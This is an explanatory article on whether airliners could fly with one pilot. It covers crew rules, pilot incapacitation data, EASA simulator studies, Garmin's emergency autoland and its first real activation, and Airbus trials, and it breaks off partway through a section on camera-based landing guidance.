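Airworthiness rules determine how many people a particular type of aircraft needs, while operating rules set a minimum for airlines whatever the type.

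The airworthiness rule on minimum crew, 25.1523, has nearly the same wording in the United States and Europe. The manufacturer must show that this crew can operate the aircraft safely, given each person's workload, the controls each can reach and the kinds of flight the approval covers. The workload test covers six tasks: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and systems, and making command decisions. Autoland helps mainly with controlling the flight path.

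Rule 25.1523 does not set a number of pilots, so a large aircraft that one person could manage might pass its workload test, but the operating rules prevent airlines from flying it with one pilot. In the United States, rule 121.385 requires at least two pilots on every airline flight. For commercial flights at night or on instruments, Europe's ORO.FC.200 requires two pilots in any jet and in any turboprop with more than nine passenger seats. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) concludes that Europe would have to revise this rule before one pilot could fly an airliner, and that the aircraft would still have to pass the workload test.

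Some small jets are already approved to fly with one pilot, including the Cessna Citation 525, the Pilatus PC-24 and the HondaJet. Single-pilot flights in the HondaJet require a working autopilot and two quick-reference checklists. Regulators accept a higher risk in small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash. An airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many people.

Airliner cockpit crews have shrunk before. The Trident carried three people, and the Boeing 747-400 did away with the 747's flight engineer in 1989. Going from three to two still left one pilot to check the other and to take over, but a single pilot would have nobody to do either.

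### What happens when a pilot falls ill

A second pilot can take over if the other is incapacitated. According to FAA guidance quoted by Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, there were 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on US scheduled airlines from 1980 to 1989, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. In on-demand commercial flying, such as charter, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

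The difference is probably smaller than it looks. The figures come from accident investigators, who are more likely to hear of a lone pilot's illness if the aircraft crashes. The 32 deaths may also include passengers, so not every case was necessarily fatal. And even with 51 recoveries in 51 cases, the second pilot's failure rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Still, it is hard to imagine a bias large enough to explain the whole difference.

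ICAO's *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* concludes that training can virtually eliminate the risk from physical incapacitation when there are two pilots. It describes a 1984 study in which a British airline simulated more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations at critical moments during routine pilot checks.

### The 1% rule

Many aviation authorities let an airline pilot keep flying with a medical condition if the chance of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1% a year. They accept that much risk because they assume a healthy second pilot can take over.

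The derivation starts with a target of one fatal accident from any cause in ten million flight hours. Medical incapacitation may account for a hundredth of these accidents, or one in a billion hours. The remaining steps show that a pilot with a 1% annual risk just meets that limit:

| Step | Chance per flight hour |
|---|---|
| A 1% annual risk, spread over the 8,760 hours in a year | About 1 in 1 million |
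| The pilot collapses in a critical phase, which takes up a tenth of the flight | 1 in 10 million |
| The other pilot fails to recover the aircraft, once in 100 such cases | 1 in 1 billion |

The critical phases are take-off, the initial climb, the approach and the landing, when the aircraft is close to the ground. The calculation assumes that the second pilot always copes during the rest of the flight. It also covers only one of the two pilots, and counting both would double the result, so the rule is a rough standard.

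Without a second pilot, neither reduction in the table applies. A pilot's collapse during the cruise is then as deadly as one on the approach, because nobody is left to land the aircraft. If nothing else can fly it to a runway, the chance of a fatal accident is about one in a million per hour, a thousand times the limit.

To get back to one in a billion, either doctors could accept only pilots with an annual risk of incapacitation below about 0.001%, or an automatic system could save the aircraft in at least 999 out of 1,000 cases. Proving that success rate by trials alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row. The next section looks at whether emergency autoland could reach it.

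### How often it really happens

EASA's researchers give two different rates of in-flight medical incapacitation among pilots, though both sources cite the same 2004 FAA study. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) gives up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours, while Roelen and van Droogenbroeck give 0.45 per ten million. The FAA study, by DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, counted 39 incapacitations among US airline pilots from 1993 to 1998.

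The higher rate must be correct, because it implies about 87 million flight hours in six years, or 14 million a year, which is reasonable for US airlines at the time. The lower rate would imply ten times as much flying.

The FAA study also counted 11 cases of impairment, in which a pilot was unwell but could still do part of the job. Two of the 47 flights with a medical event (4%) had nonfatal accidents, so a second pilot does not guarantee a safe outcome.

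If each flight had one pilot instead of two, that pilot would become incapacitated on about 22 flights a year, assuming airlines worldwide fly about 100 million hours a year. Today, another pilot takes over when this happens. In October 2024, for example, the captain of a Turkish Airlines flight from Seattle to Istanbul died on the way, and the other pilots landed in New York.

A pilot's risk of sudden and complete incapacitation depends heavily on age. Roelen and colleagues reproduce estimates of this risk that start from the health of the general population and adjust for the better health of pilots. The low estimate uses deaths from heart and circulatory disease, and the high one uses hospital admissions.

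| Age | Low estimate, per hour | High estimate, per hour | High estimate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–44 | 1 in 880 million | 1 in 17 million | 0.05% |
| 45–54 | 1 in 88 million | 1 in 1.9 million | 0.5% |
| 55–64 | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 960,000 | 0.9% |
| 65–74 | 1 in 6.3 million | 1 in 610,000 | 1.4% |

The average pilot meets the 1% rule up to the age of 64, even on the high estimate. No age group meets the one-in-a-billion limit for flying without a backup. The youngest pilots come close on the low estimate, but that estimate leaves out seizures, fainting and every illness that people survive. European rules already bar pilots over 60 from flying commercial aeroplanes alone.

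### The colleague who is not quite right

A pilot can also be unfit to fly while still conscious and talking. ICAO calls this subtle incapacitation, and its causes include fatigue, lack of oxygen and preoccupation with personal problems. It is much harder to count than a collapse because airlines do not systematically report it.

In late 2023, Roelen and colleagues surveyed pilots online about subtle incapacitation and used 6,300 of the responses. On average, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about once a year, or twice per 1,000 flight hours, and taking control because of it about once every four years. Fatigue was the most common problem they described, followed by stomach upsets, and many had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so.

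These rates are probably too high. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation. Airlines and unions distributed the survey, and pilots with an incident to report were more likely to complete it. A few extreme answers also raised the averages, including one equivalent to 160 cases a year.

In the survey, pilots reported taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague about once in 20 years, which for these pilots meant once in 10,000 flight hours, more than 200 times the rate in the FAA study. Official records surely miss some cases, but so wide a gap suggests many respondents counted milder ones, such as a colleague with food poisoning. The survey is therefore better evidence that fatigue is common than of how often it occurs.

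A second pilot does not always notice quickly that the other is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, with an average of 90 seconds. An aircraft on final approach descends about 1,100 ft in 90 seconds. Standard calls, including the height calls during an automatic landing, shorten the delay because pilots learn to suspect incapacitation if a colleague fails to answer twice.

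### EASA's study of flying with one pilot

Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval to leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise, according to Travel Tomorrow. Under this arrangement, called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, so supervision of an autoland would not change. Under single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot would fly the whole flight and supervise the autoland alone.

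EASA commissioned research on both ideas with European Union funding. The Dutch and German aerospace research centres, NLR and DLR, did most of the work from 2022 to 2025. They listed what two pilots do on a normal flight and sorted these tasks into four groups: coordinating the flight, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its path and dealing with emergencies. For each situation, such as an engine failure or a sick passenger, they asked what would change if one pilot were asleep.

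They assumed that a pilot would be alone for up to two and a half hours. European guidance already lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The recovery time matters because of sleep inertia, a period of less clear thinking after waking that can last up to 35 minutes.

### Waking up to an engine fire

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier tested sleep inertia in an Airbus A320 simulator (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, 2025). They had planned to test ten crews twice each but could recruit only five, and they tested each crew once. The crews arrived at 3 a.m. after less than four hours' sleep on average. The captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the other seat.

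For three crews, the destination airport closed unexpectedly after 67 minutes and the captain woke the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the full rest period and had the same fire more than half an hour later. The table shows the average time from the fire warning to each action.

| Action | Rest completed (2 crews) | Just woken (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
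| Thrust lever to idle | 0.9 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 minute | 1.2 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The urgent actions took about the same amount of time, and clearing the warning is not urgent. This is mildly reassuring, but the captain was awake throughout and could lead. One of the three woken first officers did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both jobs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the harder case, in which the captain has collapsed and the only pilot has just woken up.

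Fatigue among the lone captains may have been the bigger problem. Four of the five reported that they were very tired, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The experiment made this more likely by starting at night and forbidding coffee and food. But long-haul pilots do fly at night, and one captain pointed out that an emergency could leave a bored, tired pilot relying on a groggy one.

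### Deciding alone

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Each crew flew one scenario in which a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack, and another in which two hydraulic systems failed. The captain left the cockpit at the start and returned about two minutes after the lone pilot called.

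In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to return to duty. The crew later changed four of those choices. One pilot had picked Lisbon without noticing that it was closed because of strong winds, and realised the mistake only while explaining the decision to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot during the first hydraulic failure, but a warning sounded and the pilot switched it back on.

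These cases show how a second pilot catches errors, but not how much worse one pilot does than two, because no crew flew the scenarios with both pilots present from the start. Two pilots can also make the same mistake. In a different crew, the captain was the first to choose Lisbon, after returning to the cockpit.

During the hydraulic failures, three of the nine lone pilots rated their mental workload above 8 out of 10, while another gave ratings close to zero. Several of the pilots said that the A350's automation had made the task manageable and that an older aircraft would have been much harder.

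The trial procedure barred the returning captain from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for sleep inertia. Most captains did not wait, and some called the rule artificial. The captains had not slept, because they spent the break in a briefing room or coffee bar. But a captain who had just woken up might also ignore the rule, and people judge their own sleep inertia poorly.

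### Why EASA could not show equal safety

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies the cruise while the other rests. It named five main problems: fatigue, sleep inertia, detecting incapacitation, the loss of cross-checking, and bodily needs. Healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours on average, but a lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for longer than that.

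A lone pilot's complete collapse may be the easier part of the problem, because the autopilot can keep the aircraft safe until someone notices. Suppose that such a collapse happens once in a million hours, and an emergency needing immediate human action once in 10,000 hours. Even if nobody notices the collapse until the rest period ends two and a half hours later, the two will coincide only about once in four billion hours.

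That calculation fails if one event causes both problems, just as a shared power supply can disable two autopilot channels. Loss of cabin pressure is the clearest example. At 35,000 ft, people can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds without supplemental oxygen. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask in that time. Lack of oxygen can also incapacitate two pilots who are awake, as it did in 2005 on a Helios Airways Boeing 737 that later crashed. Some aircraft now descend automatically if the cabin loses pressure, which protects a crew of any size.

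Subtle incapacitation is harder to deal with because the autopilot follows a confused pilot's inputs. An electronic monitor would have to match a human colleague's ability to notice an odd remark and ask about it. Roelen and colleagues found no single instrument that could do this. Heart monitors and eye trackers can give false alarms, and some pilots would refuse to wear sensors. Boeing already has a system that displays a message if the crew touch no switches for a set time. Airbus worked on a similar one, but a study on 28 flights found that a lack of pilot inputs was not a reliable enough sign of fatigue.

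Flying with one pilot for the whole flight would be harder still. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck argue that the aircraft would have to be able to fly and land itself, because the pilot might collapse just after take-off or just before touchdown. They also considered a substitute pilot on the ground, but one per flight would save nothing, and one shared between several flights might be busy when needed. Both arrangements would also need a reliable, secure radio link.

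The study has a large gap, though, because manufacturers told Zon and Roelen what their new systems should achieve but gave no details of how they would work. The researchers therefore could not judge whether these systems would replace a second pilot's checks. The study shows that nobody has yet made the case for eMCO, but it does not show that eMCO is less safe. EASA limits its own conclusion to current cockpit designs.

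### Who wants fewer pilots, and who does not

Airbus has said its technology would help crews organise their cockpit time better during the cruise. The survey gives that argument some support. If tired pilots already doze off in their seats, planned sleep should be better, and pilots already fly alone when a colleague naps or goes to the toilet. The counterargument is that one pilot's rest burdens the other, who would be alone for two and a half hours, much longer than during a 45-minute nap.

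Airlines could also save money by using fewer pilots on long flights, which carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns to sleep. European rules normally limit two pilots to 13 hours on duty, but allow up to 16 if there is a third pilot and a good place to rest. If regulators allowed two pilots to work the longer hours under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), an airline could use two pilots instead of three on some flights. Airlines have said less about this in public than manufacturers, but Reuters reported in 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on such flights.

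Assuming that duty limits would stay the same, Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit, only extra costs for equipment and training. The commercial case therefore seems to depend on longer duty hours, which would use up some of the extra rest that is supposed to make eMCO safer. Pilots in the A350 trials also saw a danger that a lone pilot might hesitate to wake a colleague for help, because if the flight could legally reach its destination only when both pilots had rested, interrupting that rest could mean diverting.

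Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. In a 2019 white paper, ALPA argued that a second pilot is a vital safety feature and that the savings from removing one would not justify the risk. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), an article by aviation doctors that ALPA reprinted, warns that a pilot who falls ill might be unable to wake the other in time. Its lead author also worked on EASA's incapacitation report, so the article is not independent support for EASA's findings.

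Unions have a stake in the outcome because fewer pilots per flight means fewer jobs, and so do companies that would sell the new aircraft or save money by using them. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they do not make the claims wrong. The simulator trials directly support the pilots' argument about checking each other. Their argument that two pilots will always be necessary is weaker, because it is a prediction about technology that does not exist yet.

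Manufacturers could settle more of the dispute by publishing their test results. EASA did little to open the debate either. According to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025), the agency asked the researchers in 2023 to stop updating their website and kept them away from public conferences because the subject was so sensitive. The researchers focused instead on consulting manufacturers, airlines, pilots and controllers directly.

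### When a pilot is the danger

In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. A LAM Mozambique captain did much the same in 2013. Both flights had two pilots, but only one was in the cockpit at the time.

A second pilot makes a deliberate crash harder but also adds another person who might attempt one. If each pilot has the same small chance q of trying, and a colleague stops a fraction s of attempts, the risk with two pilots is 2q(1 − s), compared with q for one. The second pilot therefore lowers the risk only if s is more than half. Nobody knows s, because attempts that a colleague prevents or discourages may never appear in records. In one known intervention, in 2012, a JetBlue first officer locked a captain who was having a mental breakdown out of the cockpit, and the flight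 landed safely.

Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would routinely leave one pilot alone for long periods while the other slept, and single-pilot operations (SiPO) would remove the second pilot entirely. Software could refuse dangerous commands, but it would have to let a pilot do unusual things in a real emergency, such as landing on a river. Letting someone on the ground take control would create a new target for attackers.

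EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), a safety bulletin dated 18 May, recommends that at least two authorised people stay in the cockpit throughout the flight. When one pilot leaves, a trained cabin crew member can be the second person but cannot sit in the pilot's seat. EASA had made the same recommendation in 2015 but from 2016 left the decision to airlines. The new recommendation is not compulsory, and an airline can do without the second person if it shows that its alternative is equally safe.

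Illness was the main reason for the change. Dubois's *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says* describes a 2024 flight that continued on autopilot for about ten minutes after a pilot became incapacitated while alone. A cabin crew member in the cockpit could have opened the door at once. The bulletin does not rule out eMCO, since a pilot asleep in the cockpit would count as present. But it would be odd for EASA to object to a pilot being alone during a toilet break and then approve two and a half hours alone without much stronger safeguards.

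### More automation with the same crew

Airlines can benefit from new automation without removing a pilot. Brazil's aviation authority has certified Embraer's automatic take-off system, which raises the nose of its E2 regional jets without a pilot pulling on the controls. A computer does this more consistently than people do, so the jets can take off from short runways with more passengers or fuel. Two pilots still supervise the take-off, much as they supervise an automatic landing.

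EASA wants to introduce new cockpit technology in a similar order. It plans to start with systems that help two pilots, including ones that reduce workload and monitor alertness, and to consider smaller crews only if experience shows a safety benefit. In January 2025 it moved its target date for a decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025).

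Safe flights with two pilots cannot show whether one pilot would be enough unless airlines also record who noticed each problem and whether the automation would have handled it anyway.

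## Can an aircraft land safely when no pilot can act?

Some small aircraft can land themselves when no pilot can act. Garmin, an American avionics company, makes an emergency autoland system that picks an airport, flies there and lands without a pilot. It has landed an aircraft only once outside tests and demonstrations, and the two pilots on board were conscious. No airliner in service has an equivalent system.

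### From the button to the runway

A passenger can start the emergency autoland system by pressing a button. The button is on the ceiling between the front seats in the Cirrus Vision Jet and at the top of the instrument panel in the Piper M600, according to *Emergency Autoland*, an EASA article for pilots and controllers (Franklin, 2021). The system also monitors pilot activity, the aircraft's attitude and the cabin pressure, and if it detects a problem, it can begin an autoland or an emergency descent to thicker air by itself.

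Within 15 seconds, passengers start getting messages about what is happening, both on the screens and through the headsets. Passengers in the front seats must keep their hands and feet off the controls, especially the rudder pedals, because the system moves them.

The system searches for airports within 200 nautical miles and accepts only those with a published approach based on satellite navigation. It compares runway length and width, distance, fuel, terrain and weather. If the rain or snow at the chosen airport becomes too heavy, it picks another. It avoids the main airports in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest American airports, and normally selects a smaller one nearby. If it finds nothing suitable, it keeps flying and searching, and climbs if terrain is in the way.

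Meanwhile, the transponder sends the emergency code 7700, and an automated voice transmits a mayday call on the last frequency the pilot used. Twenty-five seconds later, a second message gives the aircraft's position, the airport, the runway and the time to landing. According to an FAA safety notice that WannFly reposted on a pilots' forum, the pause gives controllers time to move other traffic. The system then repeats its message every five minutes on the international emergency frequency. Near the airport, it also transmits every three minutes on the local frequency. A passenger with a headset in a front seat can also talk to controllers.

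The aircraft follows the satellite approach while an autothrottle controls its speed, then flares and touches down. According to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Certified Piper M600* (2020), the system brakes until the aircraft stops and shuts down the engine so that the passengers can get out safely. It sends a final message to warn other pilots that the runway is blocked. A pilot who recovers can take back control at any point.

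Most of these tasks are ones that airliner autoland leaves to the crew:

| Task | Airliner autoland | Emergency autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an airport and runway | Crew | System |
| Plan a route around terrain and bad weather | Crew | System |
| Inform air traffic control | Crew | System |
| Select the approach and set the speed | Crew | System |
| Extend the flaps and landing gear | Crew | System |
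| Fly the approach, flare and touchdown | System | System |
| Brake to a stop | System, if the crew have armed the brakes | System |
| Shut down the engines | Crew | System |
| Follow controllers' instructions | Crew | Nobody |

Franklin also warns that the system may not work if the aircraft has a mechanical fault, runs out of fuel or has jammed controls, and it needs working Garmin avionics.

### How regulators approved it

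The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland system in May 2020, on the Piper M600, followed later that year by the Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet. FLYING Magazine's *Piper and Garmin Certify Autoland on Halo M600SLS* (2020) reports that Piper's last flight tests, in Florida and Kansas, included coordination with air traffic control. Daher reported 200 automatic landings in its own test programme, according to AOPA's *HomeSafe certified for TBM 940*. The FAA gave controllers official guidance in *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), published in September, four months after the first approval.

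The FAA has no rule specifically for emergency autoland. It judges each installation separately under Part 23, the airworthiness rules for small aeroplanes. According to the FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), for aircraft certified under older versions of Part 23, the manufacturer must define exactly what the system is meant to do (rule 23.1301) and classify the consequences of its failures (rule 23.1309, the small-aircraft counterpart of 25.1309).

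The manufacturer then lists the rules that the system cannot meet because they assume a pilot is flying. For each rule, the manufacturer must show that another feature makes the aircraft equally safe. If the FAA agrees, it records an "equivalent level of safety" finding. The newer version of Part 23 sets broader goals instead, which manufacturers meet using methods the FAA has accepted.

A separate FAA list (2025) identifies 17 of the older rules that emergency autoland can affect, including those on flap and landing gear controls, fuel pumps, engine shut-off, instruments and warning lights. For example, an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning light, so a manufacturer might show that the system detects the same fault and responds to it.

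European records are consistent with this approach. EASA's data sheet for the Vision Jet (EASA, 2026) gives the American certification basis as Part 23 up to Amendment 62 and the minimum crew as one pilot. It lists emergency autoland as an approved option from serial number 160. Regulators can write "special conditions" for features that existing rules do not cover. The Vision Jet has them for its autothrottle and whole-aircraft parachute, but not for autoland. EASA's data sheet for the TBM (EASA, 2026) also lists a special condition for the autothrottle and none for autoland.

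None of these documents gives a touchdown box or a maximum failure rate for emergency autoland, so outsiders cannot compare its required accuracy with the one-in-a-million limits for airliners.

### Why an emergency system can meet a different standard

AVweb's *Garmin’s Autoland*, a commentary written around the time of the first approval, pointed out that the FAA could have rejected the idea of a system that lands the aeroplane. The case for accepting such a system depends on how rarely anyone needs it.

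Suppose that a lone pilot collapses once in a million flight hours, and that every such flight would otherwise crash. A landing system that fails in one emergency out of 100 would reduce these crashes to one in 100 million hours. Even a system that failed half the time would halve them. But if an aircraft landed every two hours and used the one-in-100 system each time, it would crash about once in 200 hours.

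This argument covers only failures that happen when the pilot is already unable to fly. The equipment is also on board during every normal flight, when it could start by mistake or move the controls wrongly. Such a fault could kill a healthy pilot, who gains nothing from the system, so the usual strict limits should apply to these faults. Rule 23.1309 lets the FAA treat the two kinds of failure differently, because the manufacturer has to classify each by its consequences.

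The argument also weakens if pilots start to rely on the system. A pilot who feels unwell might fly anyway, or might press the button to avoid a difficult approach. Franklin says that pilots should not use the system when they are fully able to land the aircraft themselves.

### More than 2,500 aircraft, one real activation

*Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft had the system by October 2026. It was available on more than 15 models, from piston aircraft to business jets. Nearly 250 of the aircraft received it as a retrofit, including some Beechcraft King Airs, twin turboprops whose design is more than 50 years old.

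Four models gained approval in 2026: the HondaJet Elite II, the Embraer Phenom 300EV, the Pilatus PC-12 PRO and the Epic E1000 AX. The HondaJet and the Phenom were the first twin-engine jets with the system. Garmin expects approvals in 2027 for three Cessna Citation jets and the Beechcraft Denali.

Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one recorded activation in a real emergency. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was flying from Aspen, Colorado, to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver to position for another flight. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 ft.

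The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency descent mode engaged automatically. They then let the autoland system continue, according to the operator's statement in Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025). The aircraft landed safely at about 2:20 p.m. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that it flew on to Oklahoma the next day at 11,000 ft, low enough for pilots to manage without cabin pressure.

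Neither pilot was incapacitated, but the automated radio messages included the words "pilot incapacitation", and AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* initially reported this as fact. The standard message includes those words whether or not they are true. A message such as "pilot may be incapacitated" would be more accurate, and controllers would still know not to expect a reply.

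Officials have said less about the pilots' condition. According to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025), the FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that an emergency autoland system "was activated". The agency opened an investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, said only that it was gathering information to decide whether to investigate, according to a statement reposted in an Italian forum thread, *La prima volta dell'Autoland*. Neither agency seems to have published findings. The detailed account therefore comes from the operator, which has an interest in how people judge its crew's decision.

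That decision is easy to defend because lack of oxygen affects people's judgement before they notice it. Pilots who have just lost cabin pressure therefore have reason to distrust their sense that they are fine.

The landing shows that the whole sequence can work outside a test, on a retrofitted aircraft with a real fault and in real traffic. It does not show that the system saved anyone, since the pilots could probably have landed by themselves. It also did not test whether the system would recognise an unconscious pilot in time. One success in one attempt is almost useless for estimating reliability, because even a system that fails 95% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding on a single attempt.

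More evidence will come slowly. If each of the 2,500 aircraft flies 200 hours a year, the fleet flies 500,000 hours a year. At a rate of one pilot collapse per million hours, there would be one collapse every two years. Private pilots may be less healthy than airline pilots, so the rate could be higher, but even ten times as many cases would be only five a year.

### Airbus' tests on an A350

Airbus has tested similar functions on a large airliner. Its *Developments in flight safety and operational efficiency* (2023) announced that its research subsidiary Airbus UpNext had begun trials of a system called DragonFly on an A350-1000 test aircraft. DragonFly combines automatic diversion during cruise, automatic landing and help with taxiing.

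In one test, the engineers simulated an incapacitated crew. DragonFly produced a new route and landing plan that accounted for weather, terrain and flight zones, and communicated with air traffic control, according to Airport Industry-News' *Airbus demonstrates pilot assistance technologies at Toulouse-Blagnac*. On the ground, it warned the pilots of obstacles and gave them guidance, according to AVweb's *Airbus Tests Pilot Assistance Technologies*. It also uses cameras to recognise its surroundings.

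In *Autonomous flight*, Airbus sets a more ambitious aim for the landing function, which is to work "whatever the weather conditions". The same page describes the company's work on extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). The two projects complement each other because automatic diversion could protect an aircraft if the only pilot at the controls collapsed during the cruise.

The tests were at a much earlier stage than Garmin's product. Airbus said it wanted to find out whether such systems were feasible and worth exploring further. A simulated emergency on a test aircraft can show that the software produces a sensible plan, but not how often it would fail across thousands of routes, airports and faults.

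### What a large airliner would still need

The system could be useful as an extra safeguard on an airliner with two pilots even if it sometimes failed. But if it replaced the second pilot, it would have to save the aircraft in at least 999 of 1,000 emergencies to meet the one-in-a-billion limit in the previous section.

Nobody has shown that emergency autoland can meet this limit. Even if all 200 of Daher's test landings succeeded, they show only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence, which is 15 times the limit. Simulation could add evidence about the landing itself, as it does for ordinary autoland, but it would be less convincing for the rest of the emergency, which is much harder to model than the last few hundred feet of an approach.

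Detecting that no pilot can act is harder on an airliner than in a small aircraft. In a small aircraft, a passenger can see the pilot collapse and press the button that starts an automatic landing. Airline passengers can't see the pilots or reach the controls because they sit behind a locked door. Cabin crew could have a button, but a hijacker might force them to press it. An automatic detector would have to recognize when neither pilot could act, and the earlier Airbus study of fatigue found that a lack of pilot inputs was not a reliable sign.

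During the cruise, the system could sound an alarm and wait several minutes for a pilot to respond. At 1,000 ft on the approach, however, the aircraft is only about 80 seconds from the ground. If an autoland is already under way, the system should probably let it finish.

**Preventing wrongful activation.** An airliner with two pilots would rarely need the system, so wrongful activations could easily do more harm than the system does good. Suppose that both pilots are unable to act once in a billion flight hours, and that one wrongful activation in 1,000 ends in a crash. Even a system that never failed in a real emergency would then kill more people than it saved if it activated wrongly more than once in a million hours. If an aircraft has only one pilot, and that pilot collapses once in a million hours, the break-even rate is one wrongful activation in 1,000 hours.

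Letting pilots switch the system off makes a mistaken activation much less dangerous. But a pilot who is confused from lack of oxygen, or who wants to crash, could also switch it off. A system that pilots could not override would protect against both, but its errors would be much harder to correct.

**Coping with other failures.** A fail-passive system is little help when no pilot can take over. The system would have to keep working throughout a diversion that could last hours over an ocean, not just for the last 20 seconds of the landing. Random breakdowns are still not the main problem, because a single channel that failed once in 10,000 hours would fail in only about one of every 3,300 three-hour diversions.

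A shared cause, such as smoke or loss of cabin pressure, is more likely to disable two healthy pilots on the same flight than two independent medical emergencies are. If 2% of the emergencies that disabled both pilots also disabled something essential to the landing, the success rate could not exceed 98%, however good the autoland was. The system would also need to carry out emergency procedures that crews now perform from checklists.

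Garmin's system can use many small airports, but a large airliner needs a long, strong runway. Landing is harder soon after take-off because the aircraft is heavier. The Vision Jet's maximum take-off weight is only 8% above its maximum landing weight, while a long-haul airliner can take off a third heavier than it normally lands. An automatic system on the airliner would have to release or burn fuel, or make a longer and harder landing.

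Airliner autoland also depends on an ILS or GLS and on set wind limits. In an emergency, landing with an imperfect guidance signal or a strong crosswind would be better than not landing, but engineers would have to program the system to choose between those risks. For example, a Category I runway in calm, clear weather might be safer than a Category III runway with a 35-knot crosswind.

Garmin's system sends messages telling controllers where the aircraft is going, but it cannot follow an instruction to turn or use another runway, so controllers have to move other aircraft out of its way. *ATM Consideration*, a paper from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA), argues that autonomous emergency systems could drastically change air traffic management. There has been only one real activation so far, so that effect is still a long way off, but a large airliner would need more from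 controllers than a King Air does.

If the airliner used an ILS, controllers would have to clear the area around the aerials. At Sydney, that area was not cleared despite a message about an autoland. The airliner would also often need one of the major airports that Garmin's system avoids. After stopping, it would block the runway until a tug could move it. At 47 arrivals an hour, closing the only landing runway for two hours would force more than 90 flights to wait or divert.

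## Can cameras and machine learning guide a landing?

A camera and a neural network can guide an airliner onto a runway when visibility is good enough, and Airbus did this in 2020. Nobody has yet shown that such a system is reliable enough to be an airliner's only landing guidance. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, which a computer adjusts during training until the network gives the right answers on example images.

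Camera guidance is attractive mainly because most runways have no Category III ILS. Acubed, Airbus' research centre in California, makes the point in *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* that an aircraft that can land itself almost anywhere cannot depend on special equipment at every airport. Cameras also do not use radio beams or satellite signals, so a taxiing A380 or a jammer does not affect them. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) treats camera guidance as a backup for when GPS or ILS is degraded.

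However, an ordinary camera cannot see through the fog that made airlines want autoland. A system that looks for the corners of the runway needs better visibility than a pilot does. At 200 ft on a normal approach, the near corners are about 870 m ahead, and the far corners of a 3,000 m runway are almost 4 km away. Category I approaches are legal with an RVR of 550 m, in which the camera would not see any of the corners from that height. It might see the approach lights, but the system could use them only if its designers had trained it to. Infrared cameras see further in some fog, but not in all of it. For now, camera guidance could bring automatic landing to more airports, but mostly when the weather is good enough for pilots to land by eye.

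### From a picture to a position

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the usual design as having three stages. In the first, a neural network finds the runway and the software crops the picture around it. The crop must include the whole runway and little else, and a mistake here spoils the later stages.

A second network then locates the corners. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), this network lays a coarse grid over the picture, scores each cell for how likely it is to contain the corner, and averages the cell positions, weighted by score. The average can fall between cells, so the result can be more precise than the grid. For example, if columns 10, 11 and 12 have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the network places the corner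 at column 11.1.

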